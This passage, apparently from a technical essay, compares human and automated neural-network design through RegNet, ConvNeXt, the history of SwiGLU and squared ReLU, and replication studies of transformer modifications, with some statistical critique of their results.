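If random choice is competitive in a well-chosen space, it might also be competitive in a different space without any search for good cells. Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* by choosing the connections at random. They call any procedure that produces networks a "network generator". The NASNet generator includes the learned program and also hand-written rules, such as one requiring each new result in a cell to combine exactly two earlier ones.

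Xie and colleagues took their own generators from the mathematics of random graphs. The best one, the Watts–Strogatz model, places 32 nodes in a ring, connects each to its nearest neighbours, and then moves each connection to a random node with a fixed probability. The best setting used four neighbours and a probability of 0.75. They turned every node into the same type of convolution, made every connection run forward, and joined several such graphs in sequence to form a network.

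Five networks from this generator averaged 79.0% on ImageNet, while ResNet-50, which uses about the same amount of computation, scored 77.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the random networks, because they had 31.9 million weights to ResNet-50's 25.6 million and Xie and colleagues trained them with an additional technique that drops random connections. In a separate test with more computation, their networks scored about one percentage point below the best networks found by search but used roughly two thirds of the computation.

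The comparison among generators is cleaner. In a set of smaller networks, those from a single generator usually differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, but the best generator's networks averaged 73.8% and another's averaged 70.7%. The choice of generator therefore mattered more than which network it happened to produce. Xie and colleagues conclude that human design had moved from "network engineering to network generator engineering". They chose the generator's few settings by trial and error, so people were still searching, but over rules for producing networks.

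### Narrowing a design space step by step

In their 2019 paper, Radosavovic and colleagues developed a way to compare spaces directly. They first sample networks at random from each space and train them all in the same way. For a sample of *n* networks with errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$, they then calculate

$$F(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[e_i < e]$$

which is the share of networks with an error below *e*. For example, if 300 of 500 networks have an error below 8%, then $F(8\%) = 0.6$. A better space has a higher curve. Because larger networks usually score better, they reweight the samples so that both spaces have the same mix of sizes before comparing the curves.

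They applied this to the spaces behind five search methods. The NASNet and AmoebaNet spaces were the worst and the DARTS space was the best, so part of the progress that papers had credited to new algorithms may have come from better spaces. People had sometimes used the results of one search to improve the next space. For instance, the PNAS space left out five operations that the NASNet search had never selected.

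A hand-made space based on ResNeXt, a descendant of ResNet, matched the DARTS space when the networks had the same number of weights and fell slightly behind when they used the same amount of computation. The training procedure again made a large difference. With the basic procedure, a selected ResNeXt network had an error of 4.90% on CIFAR-10, and the best DARTS network had 5.21%. With the longer procedure from the DARTS paper, the errors were 2.75% and 2.63%, so the DARTS network had the lower error.

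In their 2020 paper, Radosavovic and colleagues used the same curves to design a space of networks. They began with networks of four stages, each a run of identical blocks. Each stage had four settings: its number of blocks, its width (the number of filters), how much each block narrows inside, and how each block divides its filters into groups. They sampled 500 networks from the space, trained each briefly, and looked for patterns among the good ones. They then restricted the space to networks that fit a pattern and sampled again.

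| Restriction added | Free settings | Possible designs | Effect on the error curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ | Starting point |
| Same narrowing in every stage | 13 | $6.8 \times 10^{16}$ | Almost none |
| Same group size in every stage | 10 | $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ | Almost none |
| Width never falls between stages | 10 | $1.3 \times 10^{13}$ | Large improvement |
| Number of blocks never falls between stages | 10 | $5.5 \times 10^{11}$ | Improvement |
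| Widths follow a rounded straight line | 6 | $3.0 \times 10^{8}$ | Better average, best networks kept |

The last restriction came from plotting the 20 best networks. Their widths roughly followed $u_j = w_0 + w_a j$, where *j* is the position of the block, $w_0$ the starting width and $w_a$ the slope. Rounding then gives neighbouring blocks the same width, which groups them into stages. Radosavovic and colleagues named the final space RegNet. It is small enough, and its networks are good enough, that a random sample of about 32 is likely to include a good one.

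In this method, programs sampled and trained the networks, while people proposed the restrictions and decided which to keep. The result was a set of rules, which other designers can reuse more easily than a single winning network. The ranking of the spaces stayed the same with more computation, longer training, a fifth stage and other kinds of block, so the rules transferred, at least within this family of networks. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) now lists the rising widths and depths as design principles. The best networks had about 20 blocks at every level of computation, whereas designers usually made networks deeper as the available computation grew.

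Radosavovic and colleagues also compared RegNet with EfficientNet, a family that came partly from automated search. When they retrained both with the same basic procedure, EfficientNet was better at the lowest level of computation and RegNet was better at the higher ones. At the highest level, RegNet's error was 20.1% and EfficientNet-B5's was 21.5%. But EfficientNet-B5's published error, with its own longer training procedure, was 16.7%. Changing the procedure therefore made a difference of 4.8 points, more than three times the gap between the architectures. The basic procedure may also have suited RegNet better, because Radosavovic and colleagues had used a similarly basic one when designing it.

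### ConvNeXt, a published human search

Around 2020, transformers began to outscore convolutional networks on images. One leading design, the Swin Transformer, relates positions within small windows of the picture to one another. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) investigated how much of Swin's lead came from the transformer's central operation. They changed ResNet-50 one step at a time to resemble Swin while keeping it convolutional, and reported ImageNet accuracy after each change. From the second row on, each figure is an average of three training runs.

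| Successive change | Accuracy (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.1 | |
| New training procedure, same architecture | 78.8 | +2.7 |
| Move more of the blocks to the third stage | 79.4 | +0.6 |
| Cut the image into 4×4 patches at the input | 79.5 | +0.1 |
| Filter each channel separately and widen the network | 80.5 | +1.0 |
| Make blocks wide in the middle, not narrow | 80.6 | +0.1 |
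| Move the spatial filter to the start of the block | 79.9 | −0.7 |
| Enlarge that filter from 3×3 to 7×7 | 80.6 | +0.7 |
| Use a smoother activation function | 80.6 | 0.0 |
| Use fewer activation functions | 81.3 | +0.7 |
| Use fewer normalisation layers | 81.4 | +0.1 |
| Change the type of normalisation | 81.5 | +0.1 |
| Shrink the image in separate layers | 82.0 | +0.5 |

The final network, ConvNeXt, beat the Swin Transformer of similar size, which scored 81.3%. Of its 5.9-point gain over ResNet-50, 2.7 points (46%) came from the training procedure and 3.2 from the architecture. The new procedure made 300 passes through the data instead of 90 and used a different optimiser and heavier image distortion. It alone closed about half of the gap between ResNet-50 and Swin, so earlier comparisons that changed the architecture and the training together overstated the architecture's effect.

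The smallest measured gains may be noise. Xie and colleagues put the usual spread between ResNet-50 runs at 0.1 to 0.2 points, so a difference of 0.1 points between two averages of three runs is too small to establish an improvement. Liu and colleagues kept four changes with gains this small, as well as the smoother activation function, which had no measurable effect.

Other steps show how this search differed from simple hill-climbing. Moving the spatial filter lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, so a program that accepts only improvements would have rejected the change. Liu and colleagues accepted it because it reduced the computation that large filters need, and because Swin has a similar arrangement. When separate shrinking layers made training fail, they investigated and found that additional normalisation stabilised it. Unlike the evolutionary program behind AmoebaNet, they had a design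 to copy and a way to diagnose failures.

Two of the changes, filtering each channel separately and making blocks wide in the middle, had worsened results in the RegNet experiments. Liu and colleagues combined the separate filters with a wider network, which used more computation, and trained for much longer. The value of a part can therefore depend on its setting, so a researcher or program that tests it in only one setting may reject something that would be useful in another.

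Liu and colleagues write that other researchers had studied all of the changes separately over the previous decade, but never together. This fits the middle claim, that one can usefully analyse the community as a search procedure, because the community had produced the components long before anyone found this combination. A program could have found it too. If each of the 11 architectural changes could be switched on or off independently, there would be $2^{11}$, or 2,048, combinations, a tiny space by the standards of automated search. But somebody would first have had to choose those 11 changes, which was the part that depended on knowing the literature.

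The resulting hand-made networks were about as good as the best searched ones. When trained on ImageNet alone, the largest ConvNeXt reached 85.5% accuracy, and EfficientNetV2-L, a searched network, reached 85.7%. With additional training on a larger collection of photographs, the best scores were 87.8% for ConvNeXt and 87.3% for EfficientNetV2. However, that ConvNeXt had 350 million weights, while the EfficientNetV2 had 208 million.

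### Selection for speed

Besides accuracy, speed on the available hardware helped a design survive. Liu and colleagues point out that GPUs, the processors that train most of these networks, run VGG's 3×3 filters very efficiently. A researcher who uses such filters can test more variants in the same time, which gives those designs an advantage in later rounds of the search.

Counting arithmetic operations does not fully measure this advantage. In the RegNet experiments, running time could depend more on the number of values the layers produced than on the number of multiplications they performed. EfficientNet-B5 took 504 milliseconds to process 64 images, while a more accurate RegNet took 113. Speed may also affect the results of automated search. Real and colleagues suspect that their evolutionary program favoured fast networks, even though speed was not an explicit goal, because networks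 that finished training sooner could produce offspring sooner.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Paul Barham and Michael Isard had described a case involving capsule networks in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). These networks group their units so that each group can represent an object's position and orientation as well as its presence. Barham and Isard found that the networks' central operation ran poorly on existing accelerators because machine-learning software got its speed from a small set of carefully tuned operations that did not include it.

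Speed is a good reason to prefer a network, but it depends partly on how much work programmers have already put into the design's operations, and they put most of that work into operations that are already popular. A new design can therefore be slow for reasons unrelated to its quality, and so receive few trials. Capsule networks are rare in vision systems, but this is weak evidence about how well they would perform with the same software support and as many trials as ResNet received.

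## SwiGLU: a layer with both human and automated ancestors

Most current language models are transformers, and many contain a layer called SwiGLU. People designed its gate, and people and a search program separately found its activation function.

A transformer alternates attention layers, which relate the positions of a text to one another, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The original feed-forward layer multiplies a position's list of numbers by a matrix of weights, applies an activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. SwiGLU replaces the first multiplication and the activation function.

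### The formulas, and one value by hand

The original transformer used the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

Swish multiplies a number by its own sigmoid:

$$\text{Swish}_\beta(x) = x\,\sigma(\beta x)$$

At $\beta = 0$ the function is the straight line $x/2$, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the ReLU. At $\beta = 1$ it dips to about −0.28 near $x = -1.28$, then approaches zero as $x$ becomes more negative.

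The gated linear unit, or GLU, multiplies the input $x$ by two separate matrices, $W$ and $V$. It passes one result through a sigmoid and uses it to scale the other, much as the LSTM's input gate scales new information. SwiGLU uses Swish in place of the sigmoid:

$$\text{GLU}(x) = \sigma(xW) \odot xV, \qquad \text{SwiGLU}(x) = \text{Swish}_1(xW) \odot xV$$

Suppose the input is (1, 2), and one unit has the weights (1, 0.5) in $W$ and (−1, 2) in $V$. The two sums are $1 + 1 = 2$ and $-1 + 4 = 3$. The sigmoid of 2 is about 0.88, so Swish gives $2 \times 0.88 = 1.76$, and the unit's output is $1.76 \times 3 = 5.28$. The plain GLU would give $0.88 \times 3 = 2.64$.

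### How a program found Swish

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le published Swish in 2017. They found it with a program that searched for activation functions, a year after Zoph and Le had searched for recurrent cells. The program built formulas from small units. Each unit applied a unary function, which takes one number, to each of two inputs and combined the results with a binary function such as addition or multiplication. With $\beta = 1$, Swish needs only one unit, which leaves one copy of the input unchanged, takes the sigmoid of the other and multiplies the two results.

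The program tried every formula when the search space was small enough. For longer formulas, a controller network trained by reinforcement learning proposed candidates. The program scored each candidate by training a small image network with it and measuring the network's accuracy. The researchers then tried the best functions in larger networks. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in a small version of NASNet-A and by 0.6 in Inception-ResNet-v2. Those gains are several times the usual spread between ResNet-50 runs.

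### People had already proposed the function

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, started from dropout. They imagined multiplying each input $x$ by 1 with probability $\Phi(x)$ and by 0 otherwise, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The average result is

$$\text{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

The sigmoid has nearly the same shape as $\Phi$, and Hendrycks and Gimpel give $x\sigma(1.702x)$, which is Swish with $\beta = 1.702$, as a fast approximation to the GELU. In the 2023 revision of their paper, they also name $x\sigma(x)$ the SiLU, or sigmoid linear unit, and report that it did worse than the GELU but usually better than the ReLU.

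Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) derived the same function differently in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*. They had earlier estimated the value of a game position by the negative expected energy of a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. That quantity contains the sum $\sum_k z_k\sigma(z_k)$, where $z_k$ is the input to hidden unit *k*, so they tried $z\sigma(z)$ as an activation function in ordinary networks. On a simplified version of Tetris, small networks using it averaged 214 points, compared with 191 for those using ReLU. Deeper networks scored 217 and 215 respectively, which is not a significant difference.

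Neither paper gave other researchers much reason to adopt the SiLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended the GELU, and the best Tetris player in Elfwing and colleagues' experiments, which scored 263, used the SiLU's derivative. The later search tested the SiLU on large image networks, where many more researchers would notice a gain.

Reference works divide the credit differently. The *SiLU* page in the manual for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, traces the name to the GELU paper. The *tf.nn.silu* page for TensorFlow, a rival library, credits both human papers and describes Swish as "independently discovered". *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) credits Elfwing and colleagues with the case $\beta = 1$ but still calls Swish the first activation function found by automated search.

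Such coincidences are likely when many people try short formulas. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) surveys 400 activation functions.

### Eight layers and no explanation

People designed the gate without automated search. Dauphin and colleagues introduced the GLU in 2016 for convolutional language models. They also suggested a version with no activation function, the bilinear layer, and attributed it to a 2007 paper by Mnih and Hinton.

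Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put these gates into the transformer's feed-forward layer. He compared three ordinary layers with five gated ones that differed only in the activation function on the gate. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so he reduced its hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights and the amount of computation equal. He trained every network to fill in missing stretches of text and then to perform language-understanding tasks. Better networks have lower log-perplexity and higher scores on the GLUE and SuperGLUE test collections.

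| Layer | Activation on the gate | Log-perplexity | GLUE average | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no gate | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 |
| GELU | no gate | 1.679 | 83.86 | 72.98 |
| Swish | no gate | 1.683 | 83.60 | 72.40 |
| GLU | sigmoid | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 |
| Bilinear | none | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 |
| ReGLU | ReLU | 1.645 | 84.67 | 73.66 |
| SwiGLU | Swish | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 |
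| GEGLU | GELU | 1.633 | 84.12 | 73.96 |

Swish alone did slightly worse than the ReLU, so the gain the search had found in image networks did not transfer to this language model. Most of SwiGLU's improvement over the ReLU layer came from the gate. Adding a gate to the ReLU layer lowered the log-perplexity by 0.032, and changing the gate's activation from ReLU to Swish lowered it by another 0.009. Even the bilinear layer, which has no activation function, beat every ungated layer on this measure. A larger comparison, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), found that Swish alone matched the ReLU and that gated layers did better.

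Shazeer's results are good evidence for gates but weak evidence for choosing SwiGLU over the other gated layers. He trained each design once at full length and four times for a shorter period, and the spread in log-perplexity among SwiGLU's short runs was 0.010, larger than its lead over ReGLU. GEGLU had the best log-perplexity, ReGLU the best GLUE average, and SwiGLU the best SuperGLUE average, while the bilinear layer answered the most questions exactly right on a reading test.

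Shazeer offered no theory of why the layers worked. He attributed their success to "divine benevolence", avoiding the kind of invented explanation that Gencoglu and colleagues had criticised the year before. Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the reasons as still poorly understood and looks for them in how gates affect the course of training. This strongly supports the middle claim, which treats the community as a search procedure, because SwiGLU came from trying a short list of variants and keeping those that scored well, which didn't require knowing why they worked.

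### From one paper to most language models

*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) reported that most large language models still used the GELU. Its experiments guided the design of BLOOM, a large open model. SwiGLU scored slightly higher than the GELU on a set of language tasks, averaging 42.95 against 42.79, but the team chose the GELU because SwiGLU had run more slowly. Further tests showed that most of the slowdown came from the layer width used with SwiGLU, 5,456 units, which did not divide evenly into the groups in which the GPU works. The team then recommended SwiGLU for future models.

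Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights that appeared in the same year, used SwiGLU, according to two catalogues of language models, *Transformer models* (2023) and *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024). Meta's LLaMA family followed in 2023. Outside researchers could obtain its weights, so many built on its design, and SwiGLU spread with it. By 2024, SwiGLU was the most widely used GLU variant in recent language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024).

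SwiGLU's closest relative, GEGLU, also remained in use. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) notes that the technical report for Qwen3, a 2025 model family from Alibaba, specifies SwiGLU, while Google's Gemma and a revised version of its T5 model use GEGLU. The measured difference between the two layers is so small that the choice probably depends more on which earlier model a team started from than on performance.

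SwiGLU has also become the standard that newer designs try to improve on. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) test newer ideas against a Llama-style baseline that uses SwiGLU. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) proposes a gate that, unlike Swish, does not grow without limit for large positive inputs.

### Squared ReLU, the program's answer

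A year after Shazeer's paper, *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched for a transformer that takes less compute to train. Shazeer and Le were coauthors, so the same people worked on both human and automated search.

Their search space was much wider than the one that produced Swish. Each candidate was a program made of basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of these operations, but a program could build it from them. Because 78% of random programs as long as a transformer became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, So and colleagues filled the starting population with copies of the transformer.

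The search used the evolutionary loop behind AmoebaNet. It scored each candidate program by the perplexity it reached within a fixed amount of computing time, so an operation that slowed each step could still score well if it let the network train in far fewer steps. At each of several checkpoints, the search stopped the weaker half of the candidates. It tried about 25,000 candidates for an average of 1.1 hours each, or roughly 27,500 hours of processor time.

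The winning program contained many changes, and some did nothing useful. One multiplied internal values by −1.12, and another shared weights inside the attention layer and usually made results worse. To find the changes worth keeping, So and colleagues ran ablations in two codebases. The two that gave robust gains were adding a small convolution inside attention and squaring the output of the ReLU. The squared ReLU turns an input of 2 into 4 and any negative input into 0.

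Squared ReLU is closely related to the gated layers. If the matrices $W$ and $V$ in ReGLU are equal, the layer computes

$$\max(0, xW) \odot xW = \max(0, xW)^2$$

which is squared ReLU. The program had therefore found a simpler relative of the layers that Shazeer had tested by hand, with two weight matrices where they have three. As with Swish, there was also an earlier human proposal. So and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Krotov and Hopfield on rectified polynomials, the family to which squared ReLU belongs, but they knew of no earlier demonstration that these functions helped transformers.

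So and colleagues report that squared ReLU beat the GLU variants in their own language models. At 537 million weights, their full design reached a perplexity of 12.69 in 8,300 processor hours, while a transformer with SwiGLU and an improved normalisation layer needed 16,500. That gap includes the effect of the convolution, and they warn that training the baseline for longer than necessary inflates such a ratio. On a task of filling in masked text, their design only matched the SwiGLU transformer. Zhao and colleagues later measured a small advantage for squared ReLU over SwiGLU, but it was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

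Squared ReLU has spread less widely than SwiGLU, although NVIDIA used it in its Nemotron-4 models in 2024. Zhao and colleagues write that PaLM adopted it too. This is probably a mistake, because both catalogues list SwiGLU for PaLM. The catalogues are second-hand evidence, but one cites PaLM's own paper for its entry.

### What "human-designed" means for SwiGLU

SwiGLU usually counts as human-designed because a person assembled it and chose the variants to test. That label is reasonable even for the layer's parts. Without the 2017 search, researchers would still have had the SiLU, which is the same function the search found, and the GELU, which does equally well in the gate. The search probably helped by making the function well known.

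The program that found Swish could not have produced SwiGLU, because its formulas only transformed a single unit's input and a GLU needs two separate weight matrices. Someone had to think of the activation function as part of a larger layer. This limit came from the program's search space, not from automated search in general. The *Primer* search space included the multiplications needed to build ReGLU, and its evolutionary search found a special case of it.

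For changes of this size, people and programs arrived at the same or closely related formulas, which gives some support to the strong claim of no difference in kind. Hendrycks and Gimpel justified their proposal by reasoning about random dropout, and Elfwing and colleagues justified theirs by reasoning about the energy of a Boltzmann machine. Neither argument implied that the function would be useful on the gate of a transformer layer, which Shazeer found out by training the networks.

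## Changes to the transformer: which ones survive an independent test

Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer, including SwiGLU, since its publication in 2017. They usually report that the new version beat the old one, but most language models contain only a handful of these changes. Two teams, five years apart, each reimplemented dozens of the proposals in a single codebase and measured them again. Their results show how often a published gain survives an independent test.

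### What a transformer block contains

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's list of numbers in a table called the embedding. A stack of blocks then revises these lists. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, which SwiGLU changes.

The attention layer computes three new lists for every position: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one position's query by another position's key gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

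$$\text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}, \qquad \text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. For example, scores of 2, 0 and −1 become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel.

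Each layer's output is added to its input through a shortcut like ResNet's, and a normalisation step keeps the numbers at a standard size:

$$y = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad z = y + \text{FeedForward}(\text{Norm}(y))$$

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a list from each entry and divides by the standard deviation. RMS normalisation skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The 2017 design normalised after each sum, but implementers soon moved normalisation to the position shown here because training worked better.

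### More than forty changes in one codebase

Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google wrote *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* to find out why so few proposed changes to the transformer had been widely adopted. They rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in the same codebase. Their baseline model had 223 million weights, with 12 layers that process the input and 12 that generate the output.

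They first trained each network to fill in missing stretches of web text, using about 34 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on three tasks: the SuperGLUE language-understanding tests, summarising articles (XSum), and answering factual questions from memory. They also trained each design from scratch to translate English into German. They kept the hyperparameters fixed, except that designs using two of the schemes for setting starting weights were trained with a different optimiser. To measure how much results varied with the random seed, they repeated the first eighth of the pretraining five times for each design. The baseline's loss at that point averaged 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

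The table gives some of the results. BLEU, the translation score, measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, and the XSum score similarly counts shared word pairs.

| Design | Final pretraining loss | SuperGLUE | XSum | BLEU | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.838 | 71.66 | 17.78 | 26.62 | 3.50 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.00 | 18.20 | 27.02 | 3.53 |
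| RMS normalisation | 1.821 | 75.45 | 17.94 | 27.14 | 3.68 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.821 | 76.77 | 17.62 | 26.82 | 2.24 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.758 | 75.38 | 18.02 | 26.81 | 3.18 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.863 | 73.67 | 10.76 | 26.58 | 3.09 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 70.13 | 14.09 | 23.91 | 0.88 |

Most changes did not help. Narang and colleagues sorted the ones that did into three overlapping groups. The first was small changes, such as gated feed-forward layers and RMS normalisation. The second was changes that needed more weights or slower training. The Switch Transformer, for instance, has 1.1 billion weights, although it uses only some of them for each token. The third was changes invented in Mesh TensorFlow, the codebase the team used for the tests. This group included the Switch Transformer and some versions of the Synthesizer, a design that supplements or replaces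 the usual attention scores.

There are at least two explanations for the success of the third group. These designs may depend on details of the code that nobody thought to report, or their inventors may have selected them because they happened to work well in that code. The test was also less independent for some winners than for most of the losers, because its coauthors included Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU, William Fedus, first author of the Switch Transformer paper, and Yi Tay, first author of the Synthesizer paper.

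The SuperGLUE column probably overstates the gains, because the baseline seems to have scored low by chance. An appendix lists what appears to be nearly the same network with almost the same pretraining loss but a score of 74.14, which is 2.5 points higher. If a team trains its baseline only once, a chance low score inflates the apparent gain of every variant compared with it.

Inventors could object that their designs needed other hyperparameters. Narang and colleagues tested this by tuning the Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly until a learned rule stops it. With the standard settings, its loss after the first eighth of training was 2.40. Only two of the 25 configurations they tried did better. The best reached 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap to the baseline's 2.182. It used a slightly larger network and cut the repetitions from 16 to 2, which gives up most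 of the original idea. One case can't settle the question for 40 designs, but it shows that fixed settings may cause much, though not all, of a design's deficit.

Coding errors are a less likely explanation. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the team's implementations, and all six who replied said the code was correct. The team concluded that changes to the transformer often fail to transfer between codebases and tasks, and cited the low rate of adoption as further support.

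### The Evolved Transformer

One of the failures came from automated search. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Le and Liang, 2019) used an evolutionary program to search an extended version of the NASNet search space, starting from a population filled with the original transformer. Slides on the Evolved Transformer also describe "progressive dynamic hurdles", a method that drops bad candidates early to save computation. The program scored candidates on translation, which Google's *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (2019) describes as a proxy for sequence tasks in general.

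*The Evolved Transformer* reports that its design set a record of 29.8 BLEU for translating English into German. It also reports that, at smaller sizes, the design matched the original large transformer with 37.6% fewer weights and beat a transformer by 0.7 BLEU at 7 million weights. At the large size, though, a well-trained version of the old design came close. *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports 29.2 BLEU on the same test for a standard transformer based on work from 2018, a year before the Evolved Transformer, and 29.7 for a smaller network chosen by random search from a family of transformers.

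Narang and colleagues tested the Evolved Transformer on different translation data, so their scores differ from the original paper's. It matched the baseline on translation, the task that had guided its search, but had a worse pretraining loss and ran about 12% slower. Its very low summarisation score is probably an accident of one combination of parts or one training run, since it scored 16.40 to the baseline's 16.94 when both networks used an older way of encoding word positions. The tests also did not cover the smallest sizes, where the claimed advantage was clearest. Even with these caveats, the gain from the automated search transferred no better than most human-designed improvements.

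### Nineteen newer changes at 1.2 and 3 billion weights

By 2026 researchers had proposed many more changes, and typical test models had grown. Zhao and colleagues, at Tencent, repeated the exercise by testing 19 changes to a Llama-style baseline of 1.2 billion weights that already had SwiGLU and RMS normalisation. Their reported count of 20 modifications includes the baseline. They trained every network on about 23 billion tokens with the same settings. Their main score was the average accuracy on twelve tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

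They trained the baseline with three seeds. Its average accuracy was 0.4829, with a standard deviation of 0.0021. They called a change significant if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the baseline average. By that rule, six changes were better than the baseline, six were worse and seven were indistinguishable from it. They then retrained a selection of the models with 3 billion weights.

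| Change | What it does | Difference at 1.2B | In units of σ | Difference at 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.009 | +4.5 | +0.010 |
| HybridNorm | Normalises before attention but after the feed-forward layer | +0.007 | +3.2 | diverged |
| QK-Norm | Normalises queries and keys | +0.005 | +2.5 | +0.014 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalises before and after each layer | +0.005 | +2.5 | +0.010 |
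| Squared ReLU | Replaces SwiGLU | +0.005 | +2.4 | +0.009 |
| Selective Attention | Lets some heads mask positions for others | +0.004 | +2.2 | +0.011 |
| QK-Norm and GEGLU | Combines two changes | +0.003 | +1.6 | +0.017 |
| Selective Attention and QK-Norm | Combines two changes | +0.002 | +1.1 | +0.012 |
| Differential attention | Subtracts one softmax from another | −0.005 | −2.5 | not run |
| LayerScale | Scales each layer's output, starting near zero | −0.009 | −4.4 | not run |
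| HyperConnections | Adds parallel shortcuts | −0.020 | −9.8 | diverged |
| AttnRes | Replaces the shortcut with a mixture of earlier layers | −0.061 | −29.5 | −0.067 |
| SSMax | Rescales the scores before softmax | −0.062 | −29.9 | diverged |
| Sigmoid attention | Replaces softmax with a sigmoid | −0.161 | −77.7 | −0.180 |

Running 19 tests at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the level by the number of tests, here 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. Of the six improvements, only Softpick and HybridNorm passed. At 3 billion weights, HybridNorm's training then diverged (the numbers grew out of control) with all three seeds, always between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of normalising after a layer in deep networks. Only Softpick passed both filters.

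Judging by pretraining loss alone would have missed some of the worst failures. Sigmoid attention's loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average accuracy was 16 points lower. The paper's description of the individual tasks accounts for at most 11 of those points, so the explanation is somewhat uncertain.

### Objections to the second test

Zhao and colleagues used a single training recipe, which can put a design that needs its own settings at a disadvantage, as uneven tuning did to the LSTM. They suggest that this may have affected LayerScale, because its layers start near zero and may need longer or different training. They chose the 19 changes to cover several categories, so the success rate doesn't describe all published changes. They also note that the reported gains for HyperConnections and AttnRes came from much larger models, and they tested only a simplified version of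 HyperConnections.

A second problem is statistical. The p-values treat σ as a known quantity, but it comes from three runs, and three runs can easily have an unusually small spread. The usual remedy is a *t*-test, which allows for that uncertainty. For one new run compared with the average of three baseline runs, it gives

$$t = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/3}} = \frac{4.47}{1.155} \approx 3.87$$

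where $x$ is the new score, and $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the three baseline runs. With only two degrees of freedom, this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06 for Softpick, before any correction for multiple tests. The published value is 0.00015 after correction. For HybridNorm the same calculation gives 0.11. The 2σ rule is also much weaker than it looks, because a worthless change would break it about 23% of the time. Among 19 worthless changes, about four would appear significant, two in each direction.

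After Softpick's first run, Zhao and colleagues trained it with two more seeds, and the three scores were 0.4922, 0.4905 and 0.4931. Comparing these with three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.005, which would not be significant after correcting for 19 tests. But the two later runs averaged 0.4918, almost the same as the first, so the first score was not just luck. QK-Norm, the only other change tested with three seeds, has a p-value of 0.015.

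However, the function that passed is not the published Softpick. In the version that Zhao and colleagues tested, with *n* the number of positions, a weight is

$$\max\left(0,\ \text{softmax}(x)_i - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)$$

whereas Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, define it as

$$\frac{\max(0,\ e^{x_i} - 1)}{\sum_j |e^{x_j} - 1|}$$

For the scores 2, 0 and −1, the first formula gives the top position a weight of 0.51 and the second gives it 0.91. Both set the other two weights to zero. Adding 2 to every score leaves the first result unchanged but makes the second formula give all three positions some weight. Zuhri and colleagues found that their function matched softmax at 340 million parameters but did worse at 1.8 billion, where its accuracy on one word-prediction test was 43.5%, compared with 49.4% for softmax. The one change that survived the 2026 test is therefore a promising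 new variant, and its success doesn't show that the published gain transferred.

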